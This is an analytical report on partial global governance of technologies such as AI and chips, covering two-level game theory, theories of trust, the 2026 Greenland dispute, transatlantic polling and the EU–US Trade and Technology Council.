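# Global governance of powerful technologies when the largest democracies are internally strained and transatlantic trust is uncertain

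## What partial governance is, and how domestic politics and distrust get in its way

Global governance of technology is the rules, institutions and shared practices through which governments manage the effects of technology across borders. Such rules exist for nuclear materials, personal data, advanced chips and weapons, and have been emerging for artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019. No world government enforces them, so they work only as long as states accept limits, apply them at home, and keep doing so after the ministers who agreed to them have left office.

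That became harder in the mid-2020s. Several of the states with the most influence over technology came under domestic strain from polarisation, unstable governments or frequent policy reversals, which make it hard for a country to make or keep foreign commitments. Transatlantic trust also weakened, meaning that each side became less confident that the other would keep its commitments and not exploit dependence. In *Introduction — Populism and the Future of Transatlantic Relations*, Riddervold, Rosén and Greenberg (2026) link these developments and argue that domestic polarisation is a more serious long-term threat to cooperation between the United States and the European Union (EU) than any single diplomatic quarrel.

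"The largest democracies" here means the United States, India and the large European states, chiefly Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. By population alone, Indonesia and Brazil would rank ahead of every European country. This report treats the EU as a bloc because it legislates for its members' common market and negotiates trade for them, though national governments keep control of defence and much of foreign policy. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020.

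### What makes governance partial

Partial governance means rules or shared practices that cover only some countries, technologies or stages of a technology's life, but still change behaviour.

Governance can be partial in the countries, technologies or stages of work it covers. Agreements range from two states to nearly all of them. A multilateral body, such as the United Nations or the Council of Europe, is a standing organisation or process open to many states under common rules. A small-group agreement joins a few chosen states, more than a bilateral deal but fewer than a multilateral one. Rules can also cover only some technologies. An export control, which is a legal limit on sending goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or foreign nationals, may apply to advanced chips but not to the programs that run on them. Other rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose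 AI models at a given time. Rules can also apply at different stages, including research, development, testing, sale and use. A ban on using a type of autonomous weapon may leave research on it unrestricted, while a government laboratory may test an AI model before its release.

The most important part of the definition is that partial governance must "still change behaviour". Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, a study of how states cooperate without a dominant power to organise them, distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, each government's policies already suit the others, so nobody has to adjust. Cooperation starts when policies conflict and governments change them to suit one another. By that standard, a deal among three states that makes one of them cancel a shipment counts as governance, while a declaration in which twenty states promise to do what they were already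 doing does not.

Agreements also differ in legal form, which affects who at home can block or undo them. A binding treaty creates obligations in international law, and in the United States it needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate. An executive agreement can also bind the country internationally, but the president concludes it without that vote, relying on existing statutes or on the powers of the office. It is therefore quicker to reach and usually easier for a later president to drop. Political declarations, such as the one issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, create no legal duty, so a government that ignores one risks only embarrassment. In technical cooperation, officials and engineers share test methods, standards or data, often with no signed text beyond a memorandum. Much of the work of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies under various names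 that test advanced AI models and study their risks, is of this kind.

Lawyers often divide these forms into hard law and soft law. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) count statutes and regulations as hard law, and standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as soft law. They observe that hard law on AI comes mostly from national and subnational governments and to a lesser extent from international ones, so much of the governance between countries depends on soft law.

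Formal institutions are usually expected to last longer than informal ones, and they tend to, but formality does not guarantee it. Riddervold and colleagues argue that formal institutions are harder to break than informal networks, which depend on the people in them. They note that after decades of closeness, the EU and the United States still have rather few formal ties and no comprehensive trade agreement. However, American presidents have left ratified treaties without asking the Senate, even though ratification required its consent.

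### How home politics reaches a foreign promise

Domestic politics most visibly gets in the way of agreements through ratification. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, uses the word for any domestic decision that an agreement needs before it can take effect. This includes a Senate vote, the consent of a ministry that must carry out the agreement, and the consent of trade unions whose cooperation an austerity programme needs. An agreement can therefore fail ratification without a vote, and the expectation of failure can be enough to end the talks beforehand.

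Elections can reverse a country's AI policy. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to write guidelines for safe AI. The order was domestic and made no commitment to other countries, but foreign officials who had planned around the agency's work had to revise their plans. The same winter, Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament was prorogued, as Faveri and colleagues recount.

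Reversal can also leave a country with two policies at once. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a project by the regulation think tank CERRE that Amazon, Microsoft and others supported, describes how Washington moved towards government influence over the whole range of AI technology while California and New York passed laws close to Biden's approach. A foreign negotiator then has to guess which American policy will still be in force in five years.

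A slower kind of damage comes from a lack of attention and staff. Robert Strauss, the American negotiator in the successful Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, recalled spending as much time on domestic industry, labour and Congress as on foreign governments. When a budget fight or a coalition crisis takes up that time, international negotiations are delayed. Staff matter too, because Keohane sees frank, continuous contact between working-level officials as an important source of knowledge about what another government will really do. Riddervold and colleagues note that the Trump administration treats more posts as political than before. They expect this to wear down such contacts over time, because each change of administration would replace more of the people who maintain them.

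Some leaders gain support at home by attacking international agreements, whatever their content. According to Riddervold and colleagues, the second Trump administration presented multilateral institutions as inefficient, elite-driven constraints on national sovereignty, and the EU as a foreign extension of its liberal opponents in the United States. A leader whose supporters hold these views can gain support by withdrawing from agreements and lose it by complying, which reverses the usual incentive. Riddervold and colleagues write as defenders of the liberal order, and their introduction asserts more than it tests about how far populism, rather than interest, drives the change. They concede that rivalry with China draws American attention away from Europe under both parties. A different president would end the attacks on agreements but not this shift in attention.

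### The two-level game

Putnam built a general account of these pressures from one unusually successful negotiation. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan agreed to make new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to end price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The governments carried out virtually all of these commitments. Putnam found that in each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but had been losing the argument at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant and, in Putnam's phrase, "let himself be pushed". American officials occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports.

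The resulting model is the two-level game. A negotiator bargains with foreign counterparts at one table (Level I) and with legislators, agencies, parties and interest groups at another (Level II). Each side's win-set is the set of all possible agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home. Both sides must approve an identical text, so an amendment made at home counts as a rejection unless the partner accepts it. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, so talks are more likely to break down as either win-set shrinks.

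A negotiator whose legislature will accept less can get better terms abroad, provided a deal is still possible. Suppose two governments are negotiating what share of their chip plants inspectors may visit. The first could win approval at home for anything up to 60 percent, and the second needs at least 40, so any figure from 40 to 60 will do. If the first country's legislature now refuses to go above 45, the only deals left are the ones that country likes best, and its partner must accept one of them or go without. If the legislature refuses to go above 35, no deal is possible. American officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks, when the secretary of state repeatedly told the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy sixty-seven senators.

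A tight domestic constraint gives a negotiator leverage only while the partner believes that a deal within it will hold, and domestic strain destroys that belief. At Bonn, the Americans worked to convince the others both that Carter faced severe limits on energy policy and that he could deliver whatever he promised. Putnam observes in a footnote that if negotiators knew for certain which agreements could be ratified at home (the win-set), they would never send home one that was going to fail. The trouble comes from uncertainty about win-sets, and a polarised country whose majority changes every few years has a win-set that is both small and shifting.

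The distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection matters a great deal for technology agreements. A government defects voluntarily, or cheats, when it could keep its word but chooses not to. It defects involuntarily when it means to keep its word but cannot get the agreement approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs practice known as the American Selling Price, but Congress never approved the change. Between 1985 and 1987, the fear of involuntary defection alone was enough to obstruct coordination, because German officials doubted that the Reagan administration would be politically able to cut its deficit, however well-intentioned the president. Distrust is mostly a worry that a government will cheat, while domestic strain mostly raises the worry that it will be unable to deliver. Outsiders often cannot tell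 which kind of defection has occurred, and a government that has cheated has a strong incentive to blame its legislature.

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging. Carter's pledge on oil prices at Bonn was one. West Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the agreement more than six months before he decided on oil prices, and the text had no clause to protect them if he backed out. Carter could have accepted their concessions and broken his pledge. But almost nobody on either side of the argument inside his administration dismissed the pledge as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done too much political and diplomatic damage.

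It is unclear how widely the model applies. Putnam calls it a metaphor and admits that the central counterfactual, what each government would have done without the summit, is hard to establish. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges the theory with archival research on the Vietnam talks. The summit also shows that internal division does not always hurt cooperation, because a divided government may contain the faction a foreign partner needs. Internal strain harms cooperation when the faction that made a promise loses power before carrying it out.

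### Whether cooperation needs trust

Keohane thinks states can cooperate without much trust. He draws an analogy with the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one. They offer less for every car, so owners of good cars stop selling. Trades that would have suited both sides never happen, even though everyone is acting rationally. Reputable dealers fix this without making anyone more honest. International regimes, meaning sets of principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge, do a similar job. They set a common standard for judging conduct, link issues so that cheating on one spoils bargains on others, and make later negotiations easier. Keohane also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so an arrangement may outlive the conditions that produced it.

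He adds a point about open governments that fits the United States closely. Partners can see into a government that leaks and argues in public, though what they see may make them suspect that its leaders cannot carry out what they agree to. They discount a closed government's promises because they cannot see into it. Openness therefore helps partners judge whether an American promise is sincere, but it also shows them reasons to doubt that the promise will last.

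The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states can build trust under certain conditions. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models mistrustful states that try to reassure one another with costly signals, which are steps that a state planning to exploit its partner would not want to take. Reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Meeting entry conditions can serve as such a signal. *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd 2001) uses the example of NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, where states committed to cooperation will make the effort to meet membership criteria and less committed ones will not. This supports small-group agreements, because applying to a group that admits everybody does not show whether a state is committed.

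Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, reverses the sequence, arguing that generalised trust, a belief about how trustworthy others are in general, comes before institutions and makes states willing to build them. If Rathbun is right, a period of distrust is a poor time to found new institutions, and Keohane's remedy is hardest to use when governments most need it. The two positions can be reconciled fairly easily, because Keohane's claim is strongest for regimes that already exist and Rathbun's is about founding them. There is less evidence than theory on these questions. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note how little empirical work there is on reassurance between states.

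When a government makes a sacrifice to show good faith, its partner learns about that government but much less about the opposition party that may hold office in three years. The sacrifice therefore does more to ease the fear that the current government will cheat than the fear that a new one will abandon the agreement, so an agreement with a strained democracy needs more than a sincere counterpart.

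### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A government is considering an agreement that will bring it a gain of 4 if its partner keeps it and a loss of 6 if the partner breaks it. The loss might come from having closed a domestic laboratory in the expectation of using the partner's. Staying out is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the partner keeps the agreement, joining pays when

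4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* > 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

Now suppose the agreement has a 0.8 chance of surviving each election in the partner country. That is high enough if it has to survive only one election, but its chance of surviving three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This is below 0.6, so the government should decline, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of bad faith.

The government can make the deal worthwhile by looking for a more credible commitment, which would raise the agreement's chance of survival. An increase from 0.8 to 0.85 per election would be just enough, since 0.85 cubed is 0.61 and the threshold is 0.6. It can also design the agreement so that a breach does less harm, for instance by keeping its own laboratory open at reduced scale. If the loss falls from 6 to 1, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, well below the agreement's chance of survival.

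| Elections to survive | Chance it holds | Expected value, loss of 6 | Expected value, loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −0.9 | +1.6 |
| 7 | 0.21 | −3.9 | +0.05 |

The calculation leaves out several things. It treats the outcome as all or nothing, although an agreement that lasts two elections before collapsing has still brought years of benefits. It treats elections as independent, although one party's re-election is evidence about the next result. It also assumes that the government doing the calculation never breaks the agreement itself. The most serious omission is that a design choice can change the gain and the chance of survival as well as the loss. Keeping a spare laboratory costs money and so reduces the gain. It may also reduce the chance of survival, because a partner who knows that leaving will do little damage may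 feel freer to leave. Keohane describes a version of this problem as moral hazard, in which agreements, like insurance policies, can encourage the carelessness they are supposed to cover. A design that reduces the loss is worth having only if that benefit outweighs any reduction in the gain or the chance of survival.

### Many institutions, none in charge

States usually face several agreements at once. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none in charge of the others. The political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea in 2004, and it is now the standard description of AI governance. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an earlier inventory of more than a hundred AI governance institutions, which are concentrated in Europe and have only a weak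 division of functions among them.

Guey and colleagues coded fifteen instruments and institutions on how they admit members, how much formal structure they have and what they prioritise. Structure was scored from 0 to 5, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. An index of priorities subtracted the weight on rights and safety from the weight on sovereignty, development and openness. The EU's AI Act scored −2.0 on the index and 5 for structure. WAICO, the organisation China proposed in July 2025 and would open to any sovereign state, scored +2.0 on the index and 1 for structure. The UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel scored 0 on the index. Guey and colleagues conclude that Western-led bodies tend to screen members by shared values and to stress rights and safety, while a second pole is forming around sovereignty and development. The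 sample is small, and because openness counts towards the sovereignty end of the index, the scoring may produce part of the pattern. They also assessed WAICO from a founding statement but several of its rivals from negotiated law, so the scores are best treated as a rough guide.

Whether this fragmentation does harm is disputed. It burdens firms most directly. Faveri and colleagues cite datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations, and report that companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check that they comply. Keohane's theory implies that fragmentation also makes bargaining between governments harder. Within one regime, a government can concede on one issue in return for a gain on another, but such exchanges are hard to arrange when the issues are spread across separate bodies, each backed by a different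 ministry at home. States can also build new institutions to contest the rules of old ones, which is how Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO.

Peter Cihon and colleagues argued in 2020 that fragmentation lets competing forums experiment and adapt, while granting that it has real costs. Under domestic strain, having several forums also helps because some may survive if others fail. If three separate arrangements each have the 0.51 chance of survival from the example above, the chance that at least one survives is about 0.88. That figure assumes that they survive or fail independently, which is often untrue. When the same government is the main sponsor of all three, one election can end them all. Overlap protects against a change of government only when the arrangements depend on different governments, or on agencies and firms that a new government doesn't want to disturb.

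## The Greenland dispute and the fall in transatlantic trust, 2025 to 2026

In January 2026 the United States threatened eight European allies with tariffs for opposing its bid to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 56,000 people. Denmark and the United States both belong to NATO, so the United States was demanding territory it was bound by treaty to defend. The governments of the United States, Denmark and Greenland settled the matter in September, but by then European officials had begun to plan for a United States they could not rely on.

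### From demand to agreement

President Trump first talked of buying Greenland in 2019. He returned to the idea in December 2024, calling American ownership and control of the island "an absolute necessity", and in January 2025 he refused to rule out economic or military force. He argued that Russia or China would otherwise take it. Denmark and Greenland rejected the idea throughout. A 1951 defence agreement already allowed the United States to station troops there without owning the island. It had chosen to shrink its presence from thousands of soldiers at 17 sites to about 200 at one, Pituffik Space Base.

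The dispute became a crisis in January 2026, shortly after American forces removed Venezuela's president. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American takeover of Greenland would end the alliance, and Denmark and several allies sent troops to the island. On 17 January Trump announced an extra 10 percent tariff on goods from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, to start on 1 February, according to RANE's *Trump's Greenland Tariff Threat Escalates Transatlantic Tensions* (2026). He threatened to raise the tariff to 25 percent if Denmark would not give up Greenland.

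The EU prepared to retaliate. The German broadcaster DW (2026) listed tariffs on €93 billion of American imports among the options, and on 21 January EU lawmakers suspended approval of a trade deal reached with Trump the previous July. In the United States, the Republican speaker of the House called the threats "completely inappropriate", and a YouGov poll found 8 percent of Americans in favour of an invasion and 73 percent against.

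Trump backed down the same day at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He first ruled out force. DW reported that he then dropped the tariffs, hours after the EU had suspended the trade deal. He credited a conversation with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, which he said had produced a "framework of a future deal". The arrival of allied troops, the threat of EU retaliation and opposition in Congress had all come within days of each other, so nobody outside the White House can say which mattered most.

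After months of quiet negotiation, Trump, Frederiksen and Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, signed an agreement at the United Nations on 22 September. The preamble to the *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand Pituffik and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It may propose more areas, but a joint committee must agree on the details. If the committee is deadlocked after 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. Only NATO members may build military installations on the island. The agreement has no end date, as Großwald's *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment* (2026) notes, and would still apply if Greenland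 became independent.

Much of this extends rights the United States already had. Washington got more bases, but not the island, by amending a 75-year-old agreement, which fits Keohane's view that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Greenland's parliament approved the deal by 16 votes to 0 on 3 November, according to B.T.'s *Grønlands parlament stemmer ja til USA-aftale* (2026), and Denmark's approved it by 109 to 0 on 19 November. After the Danish vote, the deal needs only a diplomatic note to Washington to enter into force, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026), so the US Senate has no vote on it.

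The settlement did not restore trust. Denmark's foreign minister said that it removed all uncertainty over the territory but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding (Bryant, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*, 2026). At the signing, Trump had declined to say whether an American acquisition was ruled out (ABC News, *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions*, 2026).

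### Why officials applied the lesson to technology

Scott (2026) notes in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* that the wariness between Brussels and Washington did not start with a dispute over technology. European officials still call Greenland a turning point for technology policy because European governments and firms run much of their work on American cloud services, software and AI models. This dependence looked like an ordinary commercial arrangement as long as officials assumed that no American president would exploit it against an ally. After a president used access to the American market to press for an ally's territory, they could no longer assume that he would leave access to American technology out of a future dispute.

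The dispute sped up a policy that already existed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had championed digital sovereignty since 2024, before the Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package in June 2026. Governments drew different lessons from the dispute. Scott reports that France has gone furthest in reducing its reliance on American suppliers, while Poland and other eastern states are reluctant to loosen ties with the United States, which they depend on for defence. Scott's account, which draws partly on a workshop he ran under a rule of anonymity, is better evidence of the mood among officials than of how many share it.

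Scott also calls transatlantic cooperation a non-starter for now in some areas where the two sides' aims overlap, because neither can admit in public how much they agree on. Both want stronger protection for children online, both have acted against Google's app store, and both need an agreement on how police can obtain electronic evidence held across the Atlantic. In Putnam's terms, the two governments' preferences overlap, but distrust among voters and politicians has shrunk the set of deals that either could defend at home.

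### What the polls measure

A European may distrust the American president and doubt the United States as a partner while still valuing NATO. These attitudes changed by very different amounts, and pollsters measured them with different questions.

The largest survey is *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026), for which the Pew Research Center polled 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In the ten European countries, a median of 19 percent had confidence in Trump "to do the right thing regarding world affairs". The survey also asked how reliable the United States was as a partner to the respondent's country. The table gives the share answering "very" or "somewhat" reliable.

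| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 62 | 83 | 31 |
| Netherlands | 80 | 88 | 41 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 |
| Italy | 70 | 73 | 34 |
| France | 65 | 62 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 72 | 82 | 49 |
| Poland | – | 85 | 57 |
| Hungary | – | 59 | 65 |
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 |

Most reports of these figures start from 2022, which exaggerates the fall because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and the United States was leading the effort to arm the Ukrainians. Measured from 2021, the drops are still very large, at 31 points instead of 52 in Sweden and 33 instead of 44 in Germany. Denmark was not among the 36 countries.

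The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, polled 19,481 people in 15 countries in May 2026. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports that 11 percent considered the United States an ally, down from 16 percent six months earlier and 22 percent in November 2024. Half chose "necessary partner", and a quarter chose rival or adversary. The set of countries changed between polls, so a difference of a few points means little, but the downward trend is clear.

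These dates also show that Greenland did not cause most of the fall, because the public had largely lost trust before the tariff threat. About half of the decline that ECFR measured came before January 2026. Gallup found approval of American leadership at 9 percent in Sweden and 10 percent in Norway in surveys that ended in October 2025. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (2026), 58 percent of EU citizens mistrusted the United States in March 2026, only four points more than in September 2025. Many officials, however, changed their minds because of the tariff threat.

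Support for NATO held up much better. Smeltz (2026), in *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, cites Pew surveys in 13 countries in which a median of 65 percent viewed the alliance favourably. Kobzová and Zerka found only 29 percent in favour of replacing NATO with a purely European organisation. Yet in every country they polled, most people thought the United States would not help them if they were attacked.

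Pollsters seldom ask about trust in Americans as a people. The closest evidence is in YouGov's *International survey*, where 65 to 73 percent of Americans were willing to defend the allies it asked about, while only 41 to 44 percent of people in Poland, France, Canada and the United Kingdom expected American help. That gap suggests that Europeans are judging what the US government would do, and that they are more pessimistic than American public opinion warrants.

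American opinion of Europe has fallen much less, and mostly among Republicans. Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026), a poll taken from 2 to 16 February, found that 80 percent viewed Denmark favourably and about three-quarters viewed Britain, France and Germany favourably. Britain's rating fell from 84 to 64 percent in a year among Republicans, and from 93 to 89 percent among Democrats. Smeltz reports that the share of Americans who thought European allies would help defend the United States also fell, from 62 to 47 percent in a year.

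These numbers don't measure what officials think, and officials can cooperate with a government they distrust. For example, Denmark's military intelligence service named the United States as a potential security threat for the first time in December 2025. Eleven months later, no member of the Danish parliament voted against giving American forces more room in Greenland.

### Whom the public trusts to govern AI

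People who trust a country in general may not trust it on AI, and there is little polling on AI governance. Li ran parallel surveys in the United States and China on how far people trusted various actors involved in governing AI (*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, *Global Policy*, 2026). In both countries, respondents trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between.

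People who thought AI benefits society, and people who supported international cooperation, reported more trust in a broad range of actors, including the rival. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits might therefore narrow the gaps. That is possible, but the surveys show only that these attitudes are correlated. Some people may be more trusting in general, in which case such messages would change little.

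The ranking matters for deciding who should run a joint arrangement. If the American and Chinese publics each trust the other's government least, laboratory inspections by research institutes or a third party such as the EU would meet less resistance than inspections by the other country's officials. Li did not survey Europeans, so the study does not show whether they would now place Washington closer to the ally or the rival end of the scale.

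### Domestic strain at the end of 2026

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Trump remains president until January 2029. The new majority can hold hearings and can block agreements Trump makes with foreign governments by withholding money or refusing to pass the necessary laws, but it cannot negotiate agreements that he refuses to make. A treaty would still need two-thirds of the Senate, which requires votes from both parties.

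Americans also disagree about their country's role abroad. In a Pew poll of 3,507 adults in March 2026, 82 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said that the United States contributes to peace and stability around the world. Similarly, 70 percent of Republicans and 24 percent of Democrats said that it takes other countries' interests into account. Gaps this wide give a new administration from the other party strong reason to reverse its predecessor's foreign policy, because its own voters believe that policy failed.

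France has the most unstable government of the large European states. The snap election of July 2024 left no bloc with a majority, and the National Assembly then brought down two prime ministers, Michel Barnier in December 2024 and François Bayrou in September 2025. Bayrou's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, resigned within a month and was reappointed days later. The presidency, which leads on foreign policy, has been stable, but Emmanuel Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term and will leave office in the spring of 2027. Macron had the highest median rating of the six leaders in the Pew survey, and 72 percent of Germans had confidence in him. The National Rally, the largest party in the Assembly after the 2024 election, could win the presidency. Its supporters are less hostile to European cooperation than the party's reputation suggests. Kobzová and Zerka found that they trust other European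 countries to come to France's aid, though many also want to buy Russian oil and gas again.

In Germany, Friedrich Merz's coalition of Christian and Social Democrats took office in May 2025 with 328 of 630 seats, 12 more than it needed. Merz was the first candidate for chancellor since the war to lose the first ballot. The far-right Alternative for Germany had come second in that year's election with about a fifth of the vote. With so small a margin, the coalition can pass what it agrees on, but a handful of its own members can block anything controversial.

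In Britain, Labour won 411 of 650 seats in July 2024 with about 34 percent of the vote, so it could get almost any agreement through Parliament without broad public support. The next election, due by August 2029, could change British policy sharply. Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, is one of only two parties in the 15 countries ECFR surveyed whose supporters still see the United States primarily as an ally, and a Reform government might distrust the EU more than the United States.

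Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party lost its majority in 2024 and has since depended on regional allies, but this has harmed India's foreign commitments less than its quarrel with Washington has. The United States raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025, partly to penalise India for buying Russian oil. ECFR's *How Trump is making China great again* lists India among the places where opinion appears to have shifted dramatically in Trump's first year back. Even so, Indians remained less negative than Europeans. In the Pew survey, 45 percent viewed the United States favourably and 31 percent unfavourably, though only 18 percent approved of Trump's tariffs.

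Indices of democracy allow a limited comparison of these countries. In its index for 2024, the Economist Intelligence Unit scored Germany 8.73 out of 10, the United Kingdom 8.34, France 7.99, the United States 7.85 and India 7.29. France moved from "full" to "flawed" democracy by a hundredth of a point. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which relies on ratings by country experts, classes India as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections without enough freedom to make them fair. The two organisations therefore disagree about whether India is a democracy. V-Dem also asks its experts how far a society has split into hostile political camps, which is closer to a measure of polarisation but still depends on their judgement.

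Such indices can show that institutions are weakening over several years, but not whether a government will keep an agreement. A country scores well partly because voters can remove their leaders, and a change of leaders puts commitments at risk. A partner cannot judge from Germany's high score whether its government's 12-seat majority will hold.

### Whether the decline will reverse

European opinion of the United States has fallen sharply twice before, and recovered each time after a change of president. Pew has asked Germans since 2002 whether the United States takes the interests of countries like theirs into account. The share saying yes fell from 53 percent in 2002 to 27 percent in 2007, under George W. Bush, and rose to 54 percent in 2009, Barack Obama's first year. It fell to 19 percent in 2018, in Donald Trump's first term, rose to 60 percent in 2023, under Joe Biden, and was 23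 percent in 2026.

Foreign views of the United States have also become more closely tied to views of its president. Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* (2026) gives the correlation between the two in 23 countries, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.31 in 2017, 0.34 in 2024 and 0.55 in 2026. If people dislike the United States because of Trump, they may like it again after he leaves office. But many foreigners apparently saw him as an exception in his first term, when the link was weak, and it may be stronger now because they no longer do.

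Majorities in nine of the countries ECFR surveyed, including France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, think relations will improve after Trump. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, half of Americans said relations are damaged but will probably improve under a new administration, a view held by 69 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans. Only 12 percent of Americans said relations are beyond repair.

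There is also evidence of a deeper change. Confidence in Trump has fallen even among Europeans inclined to like him. Among Italians favourable to Brothers of Italy, the governing right-wing party, it fell from 49 to 30 percent in a year. More Europeans also want independence from the United States. Bertelsmann Stiftung found that 73 percent of EU citizens wanted the Union to "go its own way", up from 63 percent in September 2024. Among people aged 56 to 69, who grew up with the Cold War alliance, the share rose from 60 to 75 percent. If governments act on this by building their own weapons industries and data centres, those will still exist when a friendlier president takes office, as will the firms and workers with an interest in keeping them.

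The polling record suggests that public opinion would recover, probably quickly, if the next president is more conciliatory. But a German official who has watched the figure go from 53 to 27, 54, 19, 60 and 23 has equally good reason to expect another rise and another fall after it. An agreement on AI or chips has to last through both, so a new president's goodwill would not be enough to make European governments depend on the United States as they did before.

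## The EU–US Trade and Technology Council and the data transfer agreements

The Trade and Technology Council, a US–EU forum of ministers founded in 2021, has not met since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. But the Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, was still in force in November 2026, even though Trump had fired members of one American watchdog it relies on and the US Supreme Court had ended the independence of another.

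### What the council did

European officials first suggested the council during Trump's first term. They wanted a way to keep talking to Washington without the high stakes of a free-trade negotiation, but his administration ignored the invitation, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. They repeated the offer to Joe Biden's incoming team in late 2020, and leaders launched the council at a Brussels summit in June 2021. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, the EU at first saw it as a way to promote trade and improve access to the American market. The United States was less interested in that. Fahey (2024), in *Democratic Leadership through Transatlantic Cooperation for Trade and Technology Reforms*, notes that it refused to use binding trade agreements and increasingly favoured soft law. The council was a soft-law body, with no treaty behind it and no power to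 make rules.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai chaired the council for the United States, and European Commission executive vice-presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis chaired it for the EU. Officials from the Commission and US departments staffed ten working groups on technology standards (including AI), clean technology, supply chains, the security of communications networks, data and online platforms, misuse of technology against security and human rights, export controls, screening of foreign investment, small firms' access to digital tools, and global trade disputes. The ministers met six times, first in Pittsburgh in September 2021 and last in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024.

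On AI, officials published a shared list of definitions, with 65 terms in its first edition, and a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. In *Global AI Governance*, Tréhu and Jorge Ricart count these among the council's main results, along with a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American AI safety institute. The EU was writing a binding law while the United States relied on voluntary guidance and an executive order. Shared definitions still had some practical use, because a company can reuse more of its paperwork if both sides mean the same thing by "risk". But neither government had to change a policy to agree on them, so by Keohane's test the agreement was closer to harmony than to cooperation.

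The work on chips required a little more of the two sides, which agreed to warn each other of signs of a shortage and to share information about subsidies so that they would not bid against each other for the same factories. Officials used the warning system to follow the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, after China restricted their export in 2023.

The council's most important contribution was to help coordinate export controls on Russia. Officials in its export control working group had been in contact for months when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and within days the two sides adopted closely matching limits on sales of chips and other technology. The United States then exempted EU countries from a rule that extended American controls to goods made abroad, because the EU's own controls served the same purpose. Governments on both sides accepted that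 their companies would lose sales. The council probably sped up the controls rather than caused them, since the war gave governments a motive, and Britain and Japan imposed similar controls without having a seat in the council.

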